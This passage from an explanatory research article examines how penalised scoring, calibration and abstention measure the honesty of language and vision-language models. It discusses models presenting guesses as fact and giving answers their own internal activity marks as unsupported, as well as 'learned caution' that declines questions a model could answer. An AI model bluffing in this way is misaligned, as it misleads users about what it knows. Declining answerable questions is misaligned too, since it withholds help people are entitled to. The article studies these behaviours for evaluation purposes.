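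| y3h2, internal-state filter | 60% | 94% | 22% → 65% |
| LLaVA-Mistral on VizWiz, IP-M3ID | 45% | 70% | 21% → 34% |

All the systems except Llama 3.2 90B removed a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, so they did more than answer fewer questions. Even the model that declined 91% of the questions was better than chance at choosing which ones to answer. But only y3h2 kept the underlying answers fixed. In the other cases, training, search or decoding may also have changed the answers, so some of the improvement may come from better answers.

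*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors that a text model corrects after training from those it withholds by declining to answer. The number of errors left is the original number, minus those withheld, minus the net number corrected (corrections less new errors). Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong. It also corrects five other mistakes and makes no new ones. It is left with 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers.

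TruthRL was compared with its starting model, which declined the same number of questions based on an outside estimate of confidence. Across nine combinations of model and question set, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for questions declined based on how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline, and its lower error rate came from correcting answers.

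The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a confidence cut-off afterwards. At the same coverage, these models' average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. These tests used text questions. A similar test on VLMs would show whether training improved the Task 1 winner's decisions about when to answer or mainly the answers themselves.

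Other researchers have tried to improve the reward itself. *CalibraRL* (2026) penalises confident errors more and varies the reward for declining according to how answerable the question seems. It reports higher precision than TruthRL. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also varies the reward for declining, and beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 sets of text questions, without reducing accuracy.

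In theory, a developer could set a model's caution by changing the penalty used in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's coverage hardly changed when they retrained it with different rewards for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward does give direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. With an outside filter, a developer can change the cut-off without retraining the model. If the competition had raised its penalty to 3, y3h2 could have chosen a stricter cut-off than 0.65 by rescoring answers it already had.

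## What a penalised score shows about calibration and honesty

A model can do well under a fixed penalty because it can answer many of the questions correctly, because its confidence is a good guide to which answers are right, or because it declines questions when its confidence falls below roughly the right threshold. The score combines all three, so two models with the same score may need different improvements. The score also doesn't directly measure honesty, because the scorer compares each answer with the answer key, not with what the model takes to be true.

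### Knowledge, separation and threshold

Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right when they answer everything. Model A is 90% confident on half the questions and 30% confident on the rest. Model B is 60% confident on all of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because at each confidence level the share of right answers equals the confidence.

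At a penalty of 1, a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. Model A then answers only the questions on which it is 90% confident and scores

0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

Model B answers everything and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Model A would get as many questions right if it also answered everything, but Model B's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. At a penalty of 3, Model A still scores 0.3, while Model B does best by declining every question.

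The next table shows the scores at a penalty of 1 if the models decide when to answer in other ways.

| When the model answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it would be right | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| When its confidence is above 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| When its confidence is above 95% | 0 | 0 |

A model that answered only when it would be right would earn a score equal to its accuracy. No real model can do this, but that score measures how much the model knows. Model A's best score is 0.20 below that ceiling and Model B's is 0.40 below, because neither model perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A badly placed confidence threshold can lower a score further. If Model A answers everything, it scores 0.20, the same as Model B at its best. A developer could double Model A's score by adding a threshold, but no threshold would improve Model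 B's.

The SimpleQA F-score does not reflect this difference. Model B scores 0.60, and so does Model A, whether it answers everything or only the half it is confident about. A guess with a 30% chance of being right is exactly at the F/2 threshold, so withholding such guesses does not improve Model A's score.

To break down a real model's score in this way, a tester needs to know how accurate the model is when it must answer every question and how confident it is in each answer. A leaderboard that lists only the final score doesn't include this information.

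### The Brier score

The Brier score evaluates a model's confidence directly. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports a confidence of *q*. The expected Brier score is

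*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Once the model has chosen its answer, it can change only *q*, and the total is lowest when *q* = *p*, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Tripathi's *VB* scoring is not proper, because a model scores best under it by always claiming 100%.

The formula also shows why the Brier score gives the two models above different scores. Both report their true probabilities, so only *p*(1 − *p*) remains, which averages 0.15 for Model A and 0.24 for Model B. However, the Brier score combines how much a model knows with how well its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence would score about 0.05, better than Model A, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong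 answers.

If Model B claimed 90% confidence on every question, its Brier score would worsen from 0.24 to 0.33. Its score at a penalty of 1 would stay at 0.20, because it would still answer everything. The penalised scores, including SIP-F1, depend only on the final choice of answers.

The Brier score is equivalent to testing a model at every confidence target. For a target *t*, let a right answer earn 1 − *t* points, a wrong answer lose *t* points and declining earn 0. This is the same ratio as a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer and 1 point for a right one, so the model should answer when its confidence *q* is above *t*. If its answer is right, it misses 1 − *t* points by declining at each target above *q*, an average of (1 − *q*)²/2 over all targets from 0 to 1. If its answer is wrong, it loses *t* points by answering at each target below *q*, an average of *q*²/2. Each average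 is half of what the answer adds to the Brier score. A score with a single fixed penalty tests the model's confidence at only one target.

### Overconfidence in VLMs

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, measured the confidence of eight open VLMs on three sets of questions about medical images. They sampled 20 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and estimated confidence from how often the answers agreed.

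| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. A model this overconfident would answer far too often if it relied on its own confidence estimates. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence averages 94%. If Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question, its 60.5% accuracy would give it an average score of 0.605 − 3 × 0.395 = −0.58.

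Byun and colleagues tried prompts that asked the models to reason step by step, state a confidence figure, or take account of a penalty for errors, but none consistently improved calibration. Variants that asked for several candidate answers helped somewhat, but on open-ended questions they only reduced the average ECE of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.356.

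Platt scaling, a simple correction applied afterwards, worked much better, reducing the same ECE from 0.419 to 0.042. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into corrected confidence. The researchers fitted the curve on questions from the same benchmarks they tested it on, so the correction may be less accurate on other kinds of image.

Platt scaling does not change how answers rank by confidence, so it cannot make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart. Model B's value is 0.5 and Model A's is 0.81. Qwen3-VL-8B's value on closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers,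 was 0.55 both before and after Platt scaling. On open-ended questions it was 0.64.

Platt scaling leaves a model's best possible penalised score unchanged, because any cut-off on the corrected confidence selects the same answers as some cut-off on the raw confidence. A developer who picks the cut-off by trial and error on test questions, as Whitehead and colleagues did, therefore doesn't need calibrated confidence. But calibration helps when the penalty changes, because the developer can calculate the new cut-off from the penalty.

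Byun and colleagues improved separation by combining confidence with a separate estimate of whether the answer was grounded in the image. This raised AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average, and from 0.64 to 0.75 for Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions.

How well a model's confidence separates answerable from unanswerable questions also depends on the task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on MM-AQA, a benchmark that mixes answerable questions with ones made unanswerable by altering the image, document or wording. When every rating below 5 counted as an abstention, the model declined 58.9% of the unanswerable science questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was 47.7%, down from 60.7% when only a rating of 1 counted. With the same cut-off on questions about long documents, it declined 76.6% of the unanswerable ones, and its accuracy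 on the answerable ones fell only from 66.8% to 60.1%.

### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports knowledge and guessing separately as well as in a penalised score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a partly correct answer or an abstention 0, with the average multiplied by 100. The researchers also calculate

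hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which include any it declined to answer. In 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Subtracting the percentage of questions each answered wrongly from the percentage it got right gives penalised scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and 0 for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its score of about −6 was higher than GPT-5's.

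The best model in the 2025 paper scored 4.8. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a score of 54 on a newer version of the test, which should be harder because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, with figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

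| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score for opposite reasons. Fable gave about 20 more right answers per hundred questions and about 20 more wrong ones. At a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2. (Fable might have declined more often if it had known that errors cost three points.)

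In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still give many wrong answers when it lacks the right ones.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can still earn a better score. Carbon's rate was almost three times Argon's, but Carbon gave ten more right answers per hundred questions and only two or three more wrong ones, so it scores higher at any penalty below about 4. The rate also leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a rate of 100%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

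According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall index the firm uses to rank models, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would earn the full 5%.

The test is text only, and Artificial Analysis benchmarks image input separately, so these rates don't show how often the same models guess about a photograph. They also don't show that a wrong answer was a guess, since the model may have been confident that it was right.

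### Honesty and accuracy

A model's answer is accurate if it matches the facts and honest, in the sense used here, if it matches what the model takes to be true. The table shows how accuracy and honesty diverge under a penalty of 1.

| What the model does | Honest? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| States a true belief | Yes | 1 |
| States a false belief | Yes | −1 |
| Presents a guess as fact, and is right | No | 1 |
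| Presents a guess as fact, and is wrong | No | −1 |
| Says "I don't know" when it doesn't know | Yes | 0 |
| Says "I don't know" when it does know | No | 0 |

A penalty for wrong answers lowers the expected score from bluffing, but the scorer still deducts points for sincere mistakes and gives full marks for bluffs that happen to be right. The model that placed the pale tussock moth in North America lost points, though it may have been honest if it had learned that false fact. A model that correctly names an object in an image it never received gets full marks for a dishonest answer.

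Researchers have to infer what a model takes to be true from its other behaviour, such as its answers when the same question is repeated or asked in another form, or from its internal activity. Saying that a model has beliefs is shorthand for such patterns.

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests the honesty of 28 VLMs on 12,158 questions that they cannot answer from the image. It defines honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and faithfully expressing what one knows, and distinguishes it from the factual accuracy that hallucination tests measure. Some questions need information from outside the picture, such as why elephants have gathered by the water. Others assume something false about the scene, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for a subjective judgement.

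On average, the models declined only 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview the fewest, at 7.4%. Zhu and colleagues chose hard cases by keeping only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so ordinary unanswerable questions might produce more refusals.

The refusal rate, the main measure, is an imperfect test of honesty even by Zhu and colleagues' own definition. Every question is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. About a third of the questions ask for opinions or philosophical reflection, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings, and a model that offers a view on that isn't necessarily misreporting anything. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by also rating the reasons for each refusal and the helpfulness of each reply. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision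 had the highest refusal rate but came last on both ratings.

### Recognising a question as unanswerable

A closer test of honesty compares how a model responds to a question with what it says when asked whether that question can be answered. He and Chen made this comparison on VAD-R, the balanced benchmark of unedited photographs described earlier.

| Models and task | Unanswerable questions declined or judged unanswerable | Answerable questions answered or judged answerable | Correct choices overall |
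|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, answering directly | 11.4% | 100.0% | 55.7% |
| Eight open models, judging answerability | 78.0% | 77.2% | 77.6% |
| Three closed models, answering directly | 16.3% | 98.0% | 57.2% |
| Three closed models, judging answerability | 94.9% | 68.4% | 81.7% |

The closed models correctly judged 94.9% of the unanswerable questions to be unanswerable, but declined only 16.3% of them when answering. For most of these questions, they gave an answer that they later judged the photograph could not support. This looks like a failure of honesty as well as vision.

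However, the size of the gap overstates the problem. When asked to judge, the closed models also called 31.6% of the answerable questions unanswerable, so the wording of the request may have made them more likely to reject any question. That alone cannot explain the result, because rejecting questions at random on a balanced test would have moved the share of correct choices towards 50%, but it rose to 81.7%.

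He and Chen also looked for the missing judgement in the internal activity of two small Qwen models, recorded just before each model began its reply. When the models were judging whether questions were answerable, a pattern in this activity separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the same pattern separated them almost as well when the model was about to answer directly (AUROC 0.90, compared with 0.92 when judging). The model's internal activity therefore contained information about answerability when it gave an unsupported answer.

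This doesn't prove that the model "knew" the question was unanswerable, since researchers can often extract information that a model doesn't use. He and Chen then trained the model to choose whether to answer or decline before it wrote anything else, using this activity as one of the inputs. Its share of correct choices rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, so the model could at least use the information.

### Telling a model that errors are costly

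If a model can estimate its chance of being right, it should decline more questions when told that errors are harmful. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a forceful instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 decline far more of the unanswerable science questions. The effect was as large on long documents, where Sonnet 4.5 went from declining 17.0% of the unanswerable questions to 71.2%, GPT-5 from 2.0% to 53.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 3.6% to 37.9%.

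The instruction warns of "extreme negative impacts" and claims that the user will be fined and imprisoned if the model makes mistakes. But it also tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident" and otherwise to reply "I Don't Know". The standard prompt does not include this option, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of permission to abstain.

Another prompt in the same study suggests that threats are unnecessary. With instructions to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer, Sonnet 4.5 declined 62.8% of the unanswerable science questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, compared with 41.7% and 59.7% under the forceful instruction. On long documents, it declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, more than under the forceful instruction, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was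 only 46.4%, compared with 64.6%.

The researchers also tried a two-step system, in which a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with "I Don't Know". The checker's instructions included "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". The next table compares three versions of Sonnet 4.5 on the science questions. The refusals of answerable questions and the scores at a penalty of 1 are calculated from the published rates, counting any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

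| Version | Answerable questions right | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 60.7% | about 0% | 1.2% | −0.34 |
| Forceful instruction | 59.7% | about 5% | 41.7% | −0.14 |
| Standard prompt with a checker | 38.2% | about 50% | 82.9% | 0.06 |

The forceful instruction made the model more selective, because nearly all the additional refusals were on unanswerable questions. The version with the checker has the highest score, but it declined half the answerable questions, and the number of right answers fell by more than a third. It scores higher because a penalty of 1 favours caution when almost half the questions are unanswerable. Most of its advantage would disappear on a test with only answerable questions, where it would score about 0.26 and the version with the forceful instruction about 0.24.

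How often Sonnet 4.5 declined also depended on how obvious the problem was. Under the forceful instruction, with step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of questions that the researchers reworded to ask for something unavailable, but only 26.2% when they masked or cropped out the relevant part of the picture. A warning about penalties cannot help much if the model doesn't detect that something is missing.

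None of these prompts stated a number of points, so they don't show whether a model can adjust its threshold to a particular penalty. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with stated penalties of 1, 3 and 9, and mentioning "I don't know" in every version. A model that used the penalties correctly would stop answering below 50%, 75% and 90% confidence. Byun and colleagues' results suggest that the open models would struggle, because even a correct threshold is of little use to a model with badly inflated confidence.

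### Honest restraint or learned caution

When a model declines often, a high penalised score has two possible explanations. The model may decline because it has no answer it takes to be true, which is honest restraint, or because it has learned that declining is rewarded on certain kinds of question, whether or not it could answer them. This learned caution can also protect users from errors, but it withholds answers the model could have given and may disappear when the questions change.

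One way to check whether a model declined questions because it lacked knowledge is to make it answer them. If it gets many right, lack of knowledge had little to do with its refusals. In their work on contrastive decoding, Zhang and colleagues used repeated attempts to decide when a model should abstain from naming a dish, counting an abstention as supported only if the model did not rank the right dish first and also failed in ten independent attempts. One decoding method made LLaVA-Mistral decline about three quarters of the photographs, and many of those abstentions were unsupported. The model's weights were the same under every method, so the extra caution did not come from a change in what it knew.

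Asking a model the same question repeatedly tests its knowledge better than its honesty. One right answer in ten may be luck. Ten identical wrong answers suggest a false belief, which an honest model would state even though Zhang and colleagues label the question as one where it should abstain. Ten different wrong answers would be better evidence that the model was guessing. Researchers therefore need to check how far the answers agree with each other as well as whether they are right.

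He and Chen's trained model improved by almost 30 percentage points on VAD-R, but only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, where questions are unanswerable for different reasons. Most of what it learned seems to have been specific to the kinds of gap in its training questions. A general habit of declining to answer without enough evidence should have carried over better, unless the model could not detect what was missing in the other images.

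The systems from the CRAG-MM competition are hard to classify by these tests. In y3h2's entry, the refusals came from a filter, and the underlying model still wrote an answer to almost every question. The Task 1 winner learned to decline during training, but its published results don't report how accurate it was when forced to answer the questions it had declined. Its positive score shows that it gave more right answers than wrong ones, but without that figure we can't tell how many of its refusals were honest.
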